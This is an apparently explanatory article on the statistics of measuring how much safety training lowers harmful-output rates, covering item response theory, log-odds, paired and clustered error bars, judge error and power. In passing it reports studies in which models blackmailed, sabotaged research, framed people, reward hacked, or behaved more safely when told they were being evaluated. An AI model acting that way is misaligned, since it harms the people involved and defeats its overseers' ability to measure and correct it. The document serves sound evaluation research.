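# Estimating how much safety training reduces harmful outputs when test items span a narrow range of difficulty

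## What the effect of safety training is and how a test suite measures it

Part of a large language model's training is meant to make harmful outputs rarer, such as answers that help with a dangerous request or damaging actions by a model working on its own with software tools. A change to the training made for this purpose is a safety intervention. To find out whether it worked, developers usually run the same test suite before and after. A test suite is a set of items, each a single prompt or scenario, with a rule that scores every response as safe or harmful. The harmful-output rate is the share of responses scored as harmful, and developers generally report how far it fell.

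*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, tested ways to reduce Claude Sonnet 4's misbehavior in honeypots, which are fictional scenarios that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. The researchers averaged results over three honeypots, in which the model could resort to blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the added training, the model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant behaved ethically in very similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. For other transcripts, the researchers generated responses under extra instructions about ethics and openness, then deleted those instructions before training. These responses contained more active reasoning about values, and a model trained on the best set of them misbehaved about 3%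 of the time.

### Three quantities that go by the name of "effect"

The fall from 22% to 3% is a change in the harmful-output rate on particular items. Anyone who has both models, the items and the scoring rule can measure it again, which is a major strength, but the result depends on all of these. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, re-examined a public collection of safety tests called HELM Safety and counted a response as safe only if two judge models both gave it full marks on a five-point scale. A more lenient rule would have lowered the harmful-output rates in their data without any change to the models.

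A model's safety level, written θ (theta), is its position on a scale where higher values mean safer responses. θ and any change in it describe the model itself, so θ should come out the same whether the developer picked easy or hard test items. Researchers can't observe θ directly, so they infer it from the model's responses, using assumptions that the rest of this section sets out.

Users and regulators mostly care about how much less often the model does harm across all the requests that people will make of it. A suite measures this only if its items resemble those requests, and developers often choose unrepresentative items on purpose. In its system card for GPT-5.6 (the document that describes a model's safety tests), OpenAI reports error rates on conversations "deliberately created to be difficult", built around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that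 these rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for challenging prompts and for representative ones.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attacks that try to get around models' safeguards, gives two reasons a test result may not reflect the population it is meant to represent. The prompts in use may differ from the prompts of interest, and the judge that scores responses may apply a different criterion from the one that matters. Its example is a category of prompts on political activities, on which earlier researchers had reported that attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Of the ten prompts in the category, complying with one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A developer who lowered the success rate on those ten prompts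 could not easily claim to have mainly reduced harm.

The three quantities can change independently. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to the honeypots lowered the measured rate without reducing misbehaviour on a separate automated audit. After Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched new simulated settings for harmful behaviour and still found it in frontier models. Because they searched for it deliberately, the rates they found cannot be used as estimates of rates in ordinary use.

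### The two-parameter curve

Estimating a model's safety level from its harmful-output rate requires a rule that connects the model with the test items. Item response theory, a family of statistical models developed for testing people, provides one by relating a test-taker's hidden trait to the chance of a given answer on each question. Large exams such as the GRE and GMAT, used in American graduate admissions, rely on it.

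Researchers applied item response theory to tests of language models' capabilities before applying it to safety benchmarks in 2026. In June, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues fitted it to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026). In August, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues did the same for eight benchmarks and 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). In a plain-language post of the same title, they explain that they borrowed the theory because researchers in psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, have spent decades working on how to infer hidden traits from answers to questions.

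Both groups use the same curve:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P(safe) is the chance that a model responds safely to one item, and exp is the exponential function. The item's difficulty, b, is the safety level at which a model responds safely half the time, not the intellectual effort the item requires. A hard item draws harmful responses even from fairly safe models, as a well-disguised request for dangerous instructions might. An easy item is so blatant that nearly every model refuses. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of a safe response rises as the safety level rises.

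If an item has a difficulty of 1, a model at θ = 1 responds safely half the time, whatever the item's discrimination a. A model at θ = 2 responds safely 73% of the time if a = 1, and 95% of the time if a = 3. When a is close to zero, the item is nearly useless for telling models apart, because safe and unsafe models do about equally well on it.

One rearrangement makes the curve much easier to work with. The odds of a safe response are P(safe) divided by 1 − P(safe), and under the curve they equal exp(a(θ − b)). The natural logarithm of the odds, known as the log-odds or logit, is therefore a(θ − b), a straight line in θ. If an intervention lifts a model from θ₁ to θ₂, its log-odds on the item change by

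a(θ₂ − b) − a(θ₁ − b) = a(θ₂ − θ₁).

The change in log-odds does not depend on an item's difficulty. On items with a = 1, an intervention that raises the safety level by 2 adds 2 logits to the log-odds of a safe response and subtracts 2 from the log-odds of a harmful one.

A shift of 2 logits is large but achievable, and a few sentences of instruction can produce something similar. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that they were under evaluation and should behave with maximum caution. Without any training, this raised the estimated safety level on a set of direct harmful requests by a median of 1.69 logits, and by as much as 3.94. θ therefore summarises only how a model behaved on the test items under the conditions of the test. A model that behaves differently elsewhere has, for practical purposes, a different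 θ there.

Estimating a and b, a step called calibration, requires responses from many models. A developer who has only two models, one from before the intervention and one from after, cannot calibrate the items alone and must either borrow item parameters from someone else's pool of models or work with the log-odds of the two harmful-output rates. Borrowing is risky because, as Spagliardi and colleagues caution, the parameters describe items relative to the models in the pool and are not intrinsic properties of the items.

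### Narrow suites, floors and ceilings

A suite has a narrow range of difficulty when the b values of its items lie close together. There is no agreed cut-off. If the b values span one logit and a = 1, a model in the middle of that range responds safely to the easiest item 62% of the time and to the hardest 38% of the time. A narrow range of difficulty is different from a narrow domain, in which all the items come from one kind of harm or one setting, such as chat requests for dangerous information or misconduct by a coding agent.

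A suite can be narrow in domain or in difficulty without being narrow in both. The Anthropic Red Team benchmark consists of 1,000 adversarial dialogues that people wrote on a broad range of topics, so its domain is wide. Yet Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the dialogues. The dialogues may differ in difficulty, but most are far below the safety level of current models.

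Those 67 models are at the ceiling, the end of the score range where nearly all responses are safe. At the other end, the floor, nearly all responses are harmful, and the curve flattens towards both ends. In a suite whose items all have b = 0 and a = 1, a model at θ = 4 gives harmful responses to 1.8% of the items, and an intervention that raises θ by 2 logits reduces that to about 0.25%. With 100 items, the developer would typically see two harmful responses before the intervention and none after. A model at θ = −4 starts with 98% harmful responses and still gives 88% after the same improvement. Statisticians describe this loss of sensitivity at both ends in terms of information, which is how much a response to an item narrows the estimate of θ.

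Models often reach the maximum score on safety suites. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, which summarises research by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, and every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the same evaluation. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 system card that recent models performed almost perfectly on its standard test of disallowed content, and that the test no longer gave a useful signal of incremental changes. It announced that it would stop publishing the results in favour of a harder set.

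Whether scores hit a ceiling depends on both the test suite and the models tested. Stewart and colleagues examined four sets of harmful requests in HELM Safety and found average pass rates between 92% and 94% on three of them and 67% on the fourth, HarmBench. They add that a set may still measure weaker models well even if current models hardly differ on it. Safety training can also create a ceiling in its own evaluation, because a suite of the right difficulty for the model before training may be far too easy for it afterward.

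Fitting the curve recovers some of the differences that a ceiling effect hides. Among the 67 models on Anthropic Red Team, estimates of θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, and two models with safe-response rates of 95.7% and 99.9% could differ by nearly five units. But a rate of 99.9% on 1,000 items means about one harmful response, so the estimates for the safest models depend on very few observations.

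### Percentage points, ratios and log-odds

Developers commonly report reductions as either a drop in percentage points or a ratio of the old rate to the new ("a threefold reduction"). Both measures depend heavily on the model's starting rate. The table shows the effect of one intervention, a shift of exactly 2 logits, on the same model across three suites that differ only in difficulty.

| Suite | Harmful-output rate before | Rate after | Drop in percentage points | Reduction as a ratio |
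|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 95% | 72% | 23 | 1.3 times |
| Medium | 50% | 12% | 38 | 4.2 times |
| Easy | 5% | 0.7% | 4 | 7.1 times |

Measured in percentage points, the intervention looks best on the medium suite and almost negligible on the easy one, where no intervention could have gained more than 5 points. If the effect is measured as a ratio of harmful response rates, it looks best on the easy suite and weak on the hard one. Counting safe responses instead reverses that order, because they multiply by 5.6 on the hard suite (from 5% to 28%) and by only 1.05 on the easy one. The change in log-odds is the same size whichever outcome is counted, because swapping "safe" and "harmful" only changes its sign.

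Neither percentage points nor ratios can therefore rank two interventions whose developers used suites of different difficulty. Suppose a second intervention has an effect of only 1 logit and its developer tests it on the medium suite. The rate falls from 50% to 27%, a drop of 23 points, which is the same drop that the 2-logit intervention produced on the hard suite. The weaker intervention also reduces the rate by a larger ratio, 1.9 against 1.3.

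The experiments of Kutasov and colleagues provide a real example. Training on the transcripts lowered the average rate across three honeypots from 22% to 3%. They also tried training on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, mixed with fictional stories about admirable AIs. That lowered the rate on the blackmail evaluation from 65% to 19%. The reduction from the documents and stories was larger in percentage points (46 against 19), but the reduction from the transcripts was larger as a ratio (7.3 against 3.4). In log-odds, the reductions were 2.1 logits for the documents and stories and 2.2 for the transcripts, too close to rank the methods. This does not establish that the methods are equally strong, since the scenarios differed and both figures carry random error. It does show that a ranking by percentage points or by ratio would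 have come mostly from the starting rates.

Percentage points are still the right unit for some purposes. If a million real requests resembled the items in the easy suite, the drop from 5% to 0.7% would mean about 43,000 fewer harmful responses, which is the number that matters to the people affected. A change in logits doesn't translate directly into a number of responses, but it is useful for comparing changes from different starting rates.

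### What the log-odds scale assumes

Log-odds are convenient because of the assumed logistic curve, which may be wrong. The logistic curve treats a drop from 95% to 72% as equal to a drop from 5% to 0.7%, and a different curve would equate different drops. The curve also places all models on a single scale, which evidence from safety benchmarks contradicts. The comparison of suites above further assumed that an intervention shifts a model equally on every item.

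Equal discrimination is the assumption with the clearest evidence against it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested it on each of their eight benchmarks and rejected it on all of them. The fitted discrimination values, a, varied by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark. Because the change in log-odds is a(θ₂ − θ₁), the same rise in safety level changes the log-odds more on items with higher a. If a model starts at a harmful-output rate of 50% and its θ rises by 2, the rate falls to 27% on items with a = 0.5 and to 1.8% on items with a = 2. Two suites of equal difficulty can therefore give different effect sizes, even in logits.

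The curve also assumes that a sufficiently unsafe model would fail every item. This assumption fails if the judge passes some harmful responses as safe, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suspect happens on HarmBench. Adding a minimum chance of passing to the curve improved its fit there by one statistical criterion, though the simpler curve still did better on a stricter one. Stewart and colleagues also found that this extra parameter considerably improved predictions on HarmBench. If a judge passes one harmful response in five, the measured rate of harmful responses on the hard suite in the table falls from 76% to 58%, which converts to about 0.85 logits when the true shift was 2. On the easy suite, the same judge still gives an estimate of 1.99.

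Averaging over items causes another distortion, even when the curve is exactly right. If the hard and easy suites from the table are combined in equal parts, the harmful-output rate is 50% before the intervention and 36% after it. That is a change of 0.56 in log-odds, although every item moved by 2 logits. The gap arises because the log-odds of an average rate differ from the average of the items' log-odds, and the more the items differ in difficulty, the more the converted figure underestimates the effect. (The 2.2 logits for the three honeypots may be an underestimate for this reason.) On a suite with a narrow range of difficulty and similar discriminations, the conversion from two harmful-output rates is close to exact. On a suite with a wide range, the developer has to fit the curve item by item, which requires calibrated items.

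## Error bars for a before-and-after comparison on one suite

Suppose a developer runs a suite of 400 items before and after a safety intervention, with one response per item, and harmful responses fall from 40 (10%) to 16 (4%), a drop of 6 percentage points. Another test of the same kind would give a somewhat different drop, and the standard error is the typical size of this random variation. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated drop. Intervals calculated this way contain the true drop in about 95 of 100 repetitions, if the standard error accounts for every important source of randomness.

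Many reports of language-model tests give no standard errors, and those that do often leave out some sources of variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger imagined pool, and adapts formulas that other sciences had long used for such experiments. Most later work on the subject builds on this paper.

### Which items, and which responses

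Two kinds of chance affect any harmful-output rate. The developer could have written 400 other items that were just as suitable. And because a model picks its words partly at random, it may refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. If x is an item's own probability of drawing a harmful response, the variance of the measured rate (the square of its standard error) is

Variance = [Var(x) + average of x(1 − x)] / n,

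where n is the number of items and Var(x) is how much x varies from item to item. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise.

A developer who only wants to know how the rate changed on these 400 items can ignore data noise and draw more responses per item to reduce prediction noise as far as the budget allows. Error bars for a claim about similar items have to include both kinds of noise, so extra responses help only up to a point. In Miller's example, where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, two responses per item cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two-thirds.

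In the extreme case of a narrow range of difficulty, every item has the same chance of drawing a harmful response, say 10%. Var(x) is then zero, and all the randomness comes from the responses. Four responses to each of 400 items give the same precision as one response to each of 1,600 items. The error bar is short, but it applies only to items of the same kind and difficulty.

Miller advises against reducing prediction noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, even though this takes less compute than drawing extra responses. At temperature zero, an item that used to draw a harmful response 60% of the time may draw one every time, and an item at 40% may never draw one. In his example, this triples the variance between items, which extra responses per item cannot reduce.

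Temperature zero doesn't even make the responses repeatable. In *Phantom Gains*, a study of models trained on their own outputs, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave a model without that training the same 200 maths problems twice at temperature zero. Nine answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Most such flips came from the way servers process requests in batches. In a further test, 16 answers flipped when the researchers sent many requests at once, and 4 flipped when they sent them one at a time.

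### Pairing the two runs

The simplest standard error for a drop treats the two runs as separate samples:

SE (unpaired) = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n},

with p₁ and p₂ the harmful-output rates before and after. For rates of 10% and 4% on 400 items it is 1.8 points. This would be correct if the developer had drawn a fresh set of items for the second run.

When both runs use the same items, the developer can subtract item by item. Let n₁₀ be the number of items that turned from harmful to safe and n₀₁ the number that turned from safe to harmful. The drop is (n₁₀ − n₀₁)/n, and its standard error is

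SE (paired) = √{[(n₁₀ + n₀₁)/n − ((n₁₀ − n₀₁)/n)²] / n}.

The difference n₁₀ − n₀₁ is 24 in the example, but many pairs of counts give that difference. If all 16 items that fail after training also failed before, n₁₀ is 24, n₀₁ is zero and the standard error is 1.2 points. If only 10 of the 16 failed before, the counts are 30 and 6 and the standard error is 1.5 points. If failures before and after training are statistically independent across items, the expected counts are about 38 and 14, and the paired standard error returns to 1.8 points.

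Pairing therefore helps only to the extent that the two models tend to fail on the same items, which usually happens when some items are harder than others for both. On a suite of equally hard items, there is little reason for the failures to overlap, and the developer should expect a figure closer to 1.8 than to 1.2. Pairing is still worth doing because it needs no extra responses, but it does need item-level results, so a reader who has only the two published rates must use the unpaired figure.

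Wang measured how much pairing and averaging improve comparisons on coding and mathematics tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison of single responses could distinguish them at the usual 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over many responses reduced this threshold to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and 4. The combination worked so well because most of the noise left after pairing was prediction noise, which averaging reduces. The balance of noise may be different in safety suites, but a developer can measure it by drawing several responses per item.

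### Log-odds from the items that changed

The counts n₁₀ and n₀₁ also give an estimate of the effect in log-odds, and the developer doesn't have to know the difficulty of a single item. Take one item, and let s₁ and s₂ be the chances of a safe response before and after. The chance of a harmful response followed by a safe one is (1 − s₁)s₂. The chance of the reverse is s₁(1 − s₂). Dividing the first by the second gives

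[s₂/(1 − s₂)] / [s₁/(1 − s₁)],

the odds of a safe response after the intervention divided by the odds before. Under the two-parameter curve this equals exp(a(θ₂ − θ₁)), whatever the item's difficulty. If all items have the same discrimination a, they all have the same ratio, and so do the expected totals over the suite. The estimate and its approximate standard error are therefore

change in log-odds = ln(n₁₀/n₀₁), SE = √(1/n₁₀ + 1/n₀₁).

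If 30 of 400 items change from harmful to safe after training and 6 change the other way, the paired estimate of the reduction is 1.6 logits, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.5. This estimate uses only the items that changed, 36 in this case. Converting the overall rates, 10% before training and 4% after, gives only 0.98 logits, because averaging over items of different difficulty distorts the result. The paired estimate avoids this by comparing each item with itself. With counts of 38 and 14, which are typical of a suite of equally hard items, both methods give about 1 logit.

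The estimate breaks down when n₀₁ is close to zero. With counts of 24 and 0 it is infinite. A common patch adds a half to each count, which gives 3.9 logits, but adding 1 gives 3.2, so the answer depends mostly on the patch. An exact binomial calculation does at least set a lower limit of about 1.8 logits, though it sets no upper one. (Intervals for the case where no harmful response appears at all need separate treatment.)

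Establishing whether there was any change is much easier. McNemar's test calculates the probability of counts at least this lopsided if each changed item were equally likely to have gone either way. For 24 against 0, that probability is about 1 in 8 million. *evalci*, a software library for comparing test results (Chandrahas, 2026), uses the exact version of this test below 25 changed items and an approximation above that.

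The estimate rests on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that all items have the same discrimination. Discriminations differ widely on real safety benchmarks, so the result is a weighted average of different shifts. The second is that the items counted in n₀₁ flipped by chance, though training may have made the model worse on some of them. Distinguishing these items from chance flips requires several responses per item, both before and after training.

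### Items that come in families

Developers often fill a suite by paraphrasing a request or by changing the names and details in a scenario. The variants tend to succeed or fail together, so each adds less information than a new item would. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. Writing d for an item's change (1 if it turned safe, −1 if it turned harmful, 0 otherwise), the developer adds up the deviations of d from its average within each family, squares each family's total, and sums over families:

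SE (paired, clustered) = (1/n) √{sum over families of [sum of (d − average d)]²}.

If every family has m items and the changes of any two items in a family have correlation ρ, the standard error that accounts for families is roughly the ordinary paired error multiplied by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Suppose the 400 items are 40 families of 10, with ρ = 0.3. The multiplier is √3.7, or 1.9, and the paired error grows from 1.2 points to 2.3. That is larger than the unpaired error of 1.8, so correlation within families adds more error than pairing removes. The 400 items are as informative as about 108 unrelated items.

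Miller found that accounting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error on real tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times the naive one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

The correlation of 0.3 is consistent with measurements on tests of model behaviour. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) wrote six paraphrases of each question, and their correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.4. Repeated responses to one prompt also form a family. Xu and colleagues drew four responses to each of 50 harmful requests, and the variance was 1.8 to 2.8 times what 200 independent responses would have given.

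A developer can avoid the formula by resampling whole families at random, recomputing the drop each time and looking at the spread. Either approach needs a fair number of families. Kaplan gives the example of a widely used question set for detecting broad misalignment, which has only eight independent questions however many replies researchers collect. Anyone who wants to use the three honeypots of Kutasov and colleagues to predict behaviour in a fourth has the same problem. A suite from one domain is effectively a single family, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much the effect varies between domains.

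### Error from the judge

Most developers have a language model score the responses, and a different judge would give different scores. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated the resulting uncertainty in applications to safety and political ideology. The usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that also accounted for the choice of judge and the wording of prompts.

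Messing's safety application used three models to judge 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Overall differences between the judges made up 44% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements about particular responses made up another 17%. Adding items does not reduce the variance from overall differences between judges. In his simulations, the usual 95% intervals became less reliable as the number of items grew, because they shrank while the error from the judge stayed the same.

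Kaplan's results appear to contradict this. His judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 replies twice, and it accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in comparisons between models. But Kaplan measured one judge's consistency with itself, whereas Messing measured how far several judges disagreed. A before-and-after comparison with a fixed judge is closer to Kaplan's case, since a judge that adds the same number of points to both rates doesn't change the drop.

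Other errors do not cancel. A judge that marks one in five harmful responses as safe would shrink the 6-point drop to 4.8 points, and its scores alone would not reveal the error. The obvious check is to rescore the stored responses with two or three other judges, which requires no new responses from the models. Messing projected that three judges and three prompt wordings would roughly halve the standard error in his safety application, at nine times the cost.

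### When the training run is the unit

Repeating the same training with a different random seed, which sets chance elements such as the order of the training data, produces a different model. The errors described so far are enough for judging whether one released model is safer than its predecessor, because both models are fixed. But a claim that a training method makes models safer also covers models the method has yet to produce, so each training run counts as only one observation, however many items the suite contains.

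Jose and Stastny (2026) faced this problem in *Shallow Beliefs*, a study of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. Models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned in unrelated ways, and they tested whether earlier training on documents that present reward hacking as acceptable would prevent that misalignment. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 such documents, then taught it to reward hack in four separate runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For comparison, they did five runs on the same model without the documents.

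The documents raised misalignment scores, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five without. The error bars in the main results pool the test samples from all the runs in a group, which the paper notes can understate the variation between runs. An appendix therefore reduces each run to a single score and applies an exact permutation test. Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, only the actual division gave a difference as large as the one observed, so p = 1/126, or 0.008, the smallest value possible with this many runs.

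The test gave the same p-value when the comparison group was five runs with an inoculation prompt, a statement during training that reward hacking is acceptable. Excluding the blackmail evaluation raised the two p-values to 0.016 and 0.024. The four runs with documents seem to start from a single document-trained model. If so, the test doesn't account for randomness in the document training.

Run-level tests need several training runs in each group to detect a difference. With three runs per group, the two-sided p-value is 0.10 even if every run in one group scores higher than every run in the other. With four per group, the same separation gives 0.03. A developer who trained one model with the intervention and one without cannot do a run-level test, and each additional run of a large model is expensive.

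The variation between runs also depends on the method, so it is hard to guess in advance. Xu and colleagues trained a model on its own answers, keeping only those that agreed with the majority of its attempts. Accuracy on maths problems changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points with three different seeds. When they kept only the reasoning that led to correct answers, accuracy rose by between 5.6 and 6.9 points with all three seeds. Kaplan trained two copies of a model on harmful medical advice with different seeds, and the share of well-behaved answers to questions about self-interest fell by 12.1 points in one and 12.4 in the other.

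The three majority-vote results have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If an intervention's effect on harmful outputs had a standard deviation of even 3 points between training runs, the standard error for a claim about the method would rise from 1.2 to 3.2 points in the 400-item example. Using ten times as many items would only lower it to 3.0. Using four training runs on the original 400 items would lower it to 1.9 or less.

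### Null runs

Formulas can miss sources of noise that nobody thought of, so it helps to do a null run as well. The developer puts the unchanged model through the whole procedure twice and compares the results as if it had been trained in between, so any difference is noise.

If a suite has 400 equally hard items, each with a 10% chance of drawing a harmful response, a repeat run of the same model will on average show 36 items turning safe and 36 turning harmful. After an intervention that lowers the chance to 4%, the expected numbers are 38 and 14. A report that the intervention "fixed" 38 items would therefore describe almost entirely noise, since about 36 would be expected to turn safe without it. The evidence for the intervention is that only 14 items are expected to turn harmful, compared with 36 in a repeat run.

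Kaplan did null runs on 40 versions of his models, comparing two samples from the same version. On the self-interest questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. This supports using his error bars to measure response noise. He also found that scores for one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which is a good reason to run the before and after tests on the same server.

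A single null run, which compares a model with itself, is a noisy measurement. Xu and colleagues counted how often a model solved a problem at least twice in 128 attempts after failing all 128 earlier attempts. In one comparison of the untrained model with itself, this happened on none of 25 problems, which suggested that the criterion produced no false gains. Over 110 such comparisons, the average rate was 5.8%. The estimate settled after about nine evaluations of the untrained model. These required no extra experiments, because every training method in the study began with a test of that model.

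### Power and a safety finding that disappeared

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real effect of a given size. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. For the 400-item example, this gives:

| Calculation | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the drop (points) | Smallest drop detected 80% of the time (points) |
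|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 1.8 | 2.5 to 9.5 | 5.0 |
| Paired, no new failures | 1.2 | 3.7 to 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Paired, families of 10 | 2.3 | 1.5 to 10.5 | 6.4 |

With families of 10, the suite would miss a true drop of 6 points about a quarter of the time.

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many items, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Miller gave an example in which detecting a 3-point difference took 969 independent questions, and suggested that new tests should have at least 1,000. Many safety tests are far smaller. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points.

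In *Phantom Gains*, Xu and colleagues tested whether training a model on its own outputs made it less likely to refuse harmful requests. With 10 prompts, the refusal rate fell by 10 points, which agreed with earlier reports that such training erodes safety. But a single prompt switching from refusal to compliance is enough to cause a fall of that size. The researchers then wrote 50 prompts, drew four responses to each, and ran the test three times on the same saved models. For the training method that had shown the 10-point fall, the refusal rate changed by −5.0, −1.0 and −0.5 points.

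The majority-vote method gave −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points in three runs on the same 50 prompts, with no change to the model between runs. The −11.5 result was statistically significant even with clustered errors, with a 95% interval from −19.6 to −3.4. If the researchers had run the test only once and got that result, they could have published it as evidence of harm.

At 80% power, the smallest change the 50-prompt test could detect was about 9 to 12 points. The researchers concluded that any real change was smaller than about 11 points. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a test with 80% power misses a change of that size one time in five. It is safer to report a null result as Kaplan does, by giving the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval.

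Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. The majority-vote test has a standard error of about 4 points, so a change must measure at least 8 points to be significant, and a true change of 3 points can reach significance only if it is measured as much larger. A real 3-point drop in the harmful-output rate after a safety intervention would be exaggerated in the same way. Kaplan saw a fall in well-behaved answers on self-interest shrink from about 18 points in a preliminary run to 12 points on new questions about the same subject. He notes that some shrinkage is expected when researchers choose a measure because it showed a large effect.

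Rare harmful outputs require the largest samples. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each model to distinguish a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with 80% power. If the replies come from paraphrases that triple the variance, the study needs about 12,000.

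## How the spread of item difficulty sets the precision of the estimate

As a model becomes safer, the standard error of its harmful-output rate shrinks, but the standard error of its estimated safety level θ grows. On 100 items, the standard error of the rate is 5 percentage points when the rate is 50% and 1.3 points when it is 1.8%. If all 100 items have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, the standard error of θ rises from 0.20 logits at 50% to 0.75 logits at 1.8%. This increase is due to the shape of the two-parameter curve, which also determines which changes in safety level a suite can measure well.

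### How much one item contributes

Suppose a suite has n items with the same difficulty b and discrimination a, and a model responds safely to each with probability P. The measured share of safe responses has a standard error of √[P(1 − P)/n]. To turn that into an error in θ, divide it by the slope of the curve, which is how fast P rises as θ rises. The slope is aP(1 − P), so

SE(θ) = √[P(1 − P)/n] / [aP(1 − P)] = 1/√[n a²P(1 − P)].

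Near the ceiling, the error in the rate shrinks, but the slope shrinks faster, so the error in θ grows. With a = 1, an error of one percentage point in the rate corresponds to an error in θ of 0.04 logits when P is 50% and 0.57 logits when P is 98.2%.

The quantity a²P(1 − P) is the item's Fisher information, I. The textbook derivation gives the same result. For one response x, scored 1 if safe and 0 if harmful, the logarithm of its probability changes with θ at the rate a(x − P), and the information is the variance of that rate. We assume that responses to different items are independent once θ is fixed, so their information adds up even when the items differ in difficulty. The standard error of θ is 1/√ΣI, where the sum runs over all items in the suite.

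| Distance between θ and b | Chance of a safe response | Information (a = 1) | Items needed to match one at θ = b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 14 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 38 |

Items that almost always or almost never draw a harmful response from a model add equally little to the precision of the estimate.

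An item with discrimination a provides the most information, a²/4, about a model whose level matches the item's difficulty, so doubling a quadruples this peak. But a more discriminating item is also useful over a narrower range. At a distance of 2 logits, an item with a = 2 has an information of 0.07, compared with 0.105 for an item with a = 1. Discriminations vary about tenfold within real safety benchmarks, so a few highly discriminating items near a model's level can provide more information than hundreds of others.

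Spagliardi and colleagues calculated how much information each item in their six benchmarks provides about a model of median safety level. The most informative items had high discrimination and a difficulty close to that level. On three of the benchmarks, AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and the biology part of WMDP, the great majority of items provided very little information.

Different items become useful as a model changes. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted the same curve to HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, and simulated a model whose ability rose steadily over 50 training checkpoints. The most informative items were very easy at the start and very hard at the end. A safety intervention that works well also changes which items are most informative, but in a single step.

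Scoring responses by degree of harm, instead of as safe or harmful, helps only partly. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended the theory to scores anywhere between 0 and 1. They use an information of μ(1 − μ)/k, where μ is the expected score and k measures how noisy the scores are. On eight of their nine combinations of dataset and metric, k was below 0.5, so one graded score was worth more than two pass-or-fail scores on an item with a = 1. None of the nine was a safety test, however, and the formula still has its peak at a score of one half and falls towards zero at both ends. (The exact formula has a second term, which they leave out because it made almost no difference on those eight combinations and made the ninth unstable.)

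### The error in a measured change

An intervention's effect on the safety level is the difference between two estimates, and each contributes its own error:

Variance of the change ≈ 1/I(before) + 1/I(after),

where I is now the total for the suite at the model's safety level before or after training. Balkır and colleagues combine errors in the same way to decide whether one model ranks above another.

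This formula has no term for pairing because the fitted curve already accounts for how hard each item is. Pairing helps with raw rates because two models tend to fail on the same hard items. The formula assumes that the intervention raises the log-odds on every item exactly as the curve predicts, and item-specific effects would add to the error. It also assumes that the developer knows a and b. If all items are equally hard, an error in their common difficulty moves both estimates by the same amount and cancels, but errors in the spacing between items on a suite with a wide range don't cancel.

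Suppose two suites each have 100 items, all with a = 1, and a model is at θ = 0 before training. Every item in the narrow suite has difficulty b = 0. In the wide suite, the difficulties are evenly spaced from −1 to 5.

| True rise in θ | Narrow: expected harmful responses | Narrow: SE of the rise | Wide: expected harmful responses | Wide: SE of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 → 38 | 0.29 | 78 → 72 | 0.40 |
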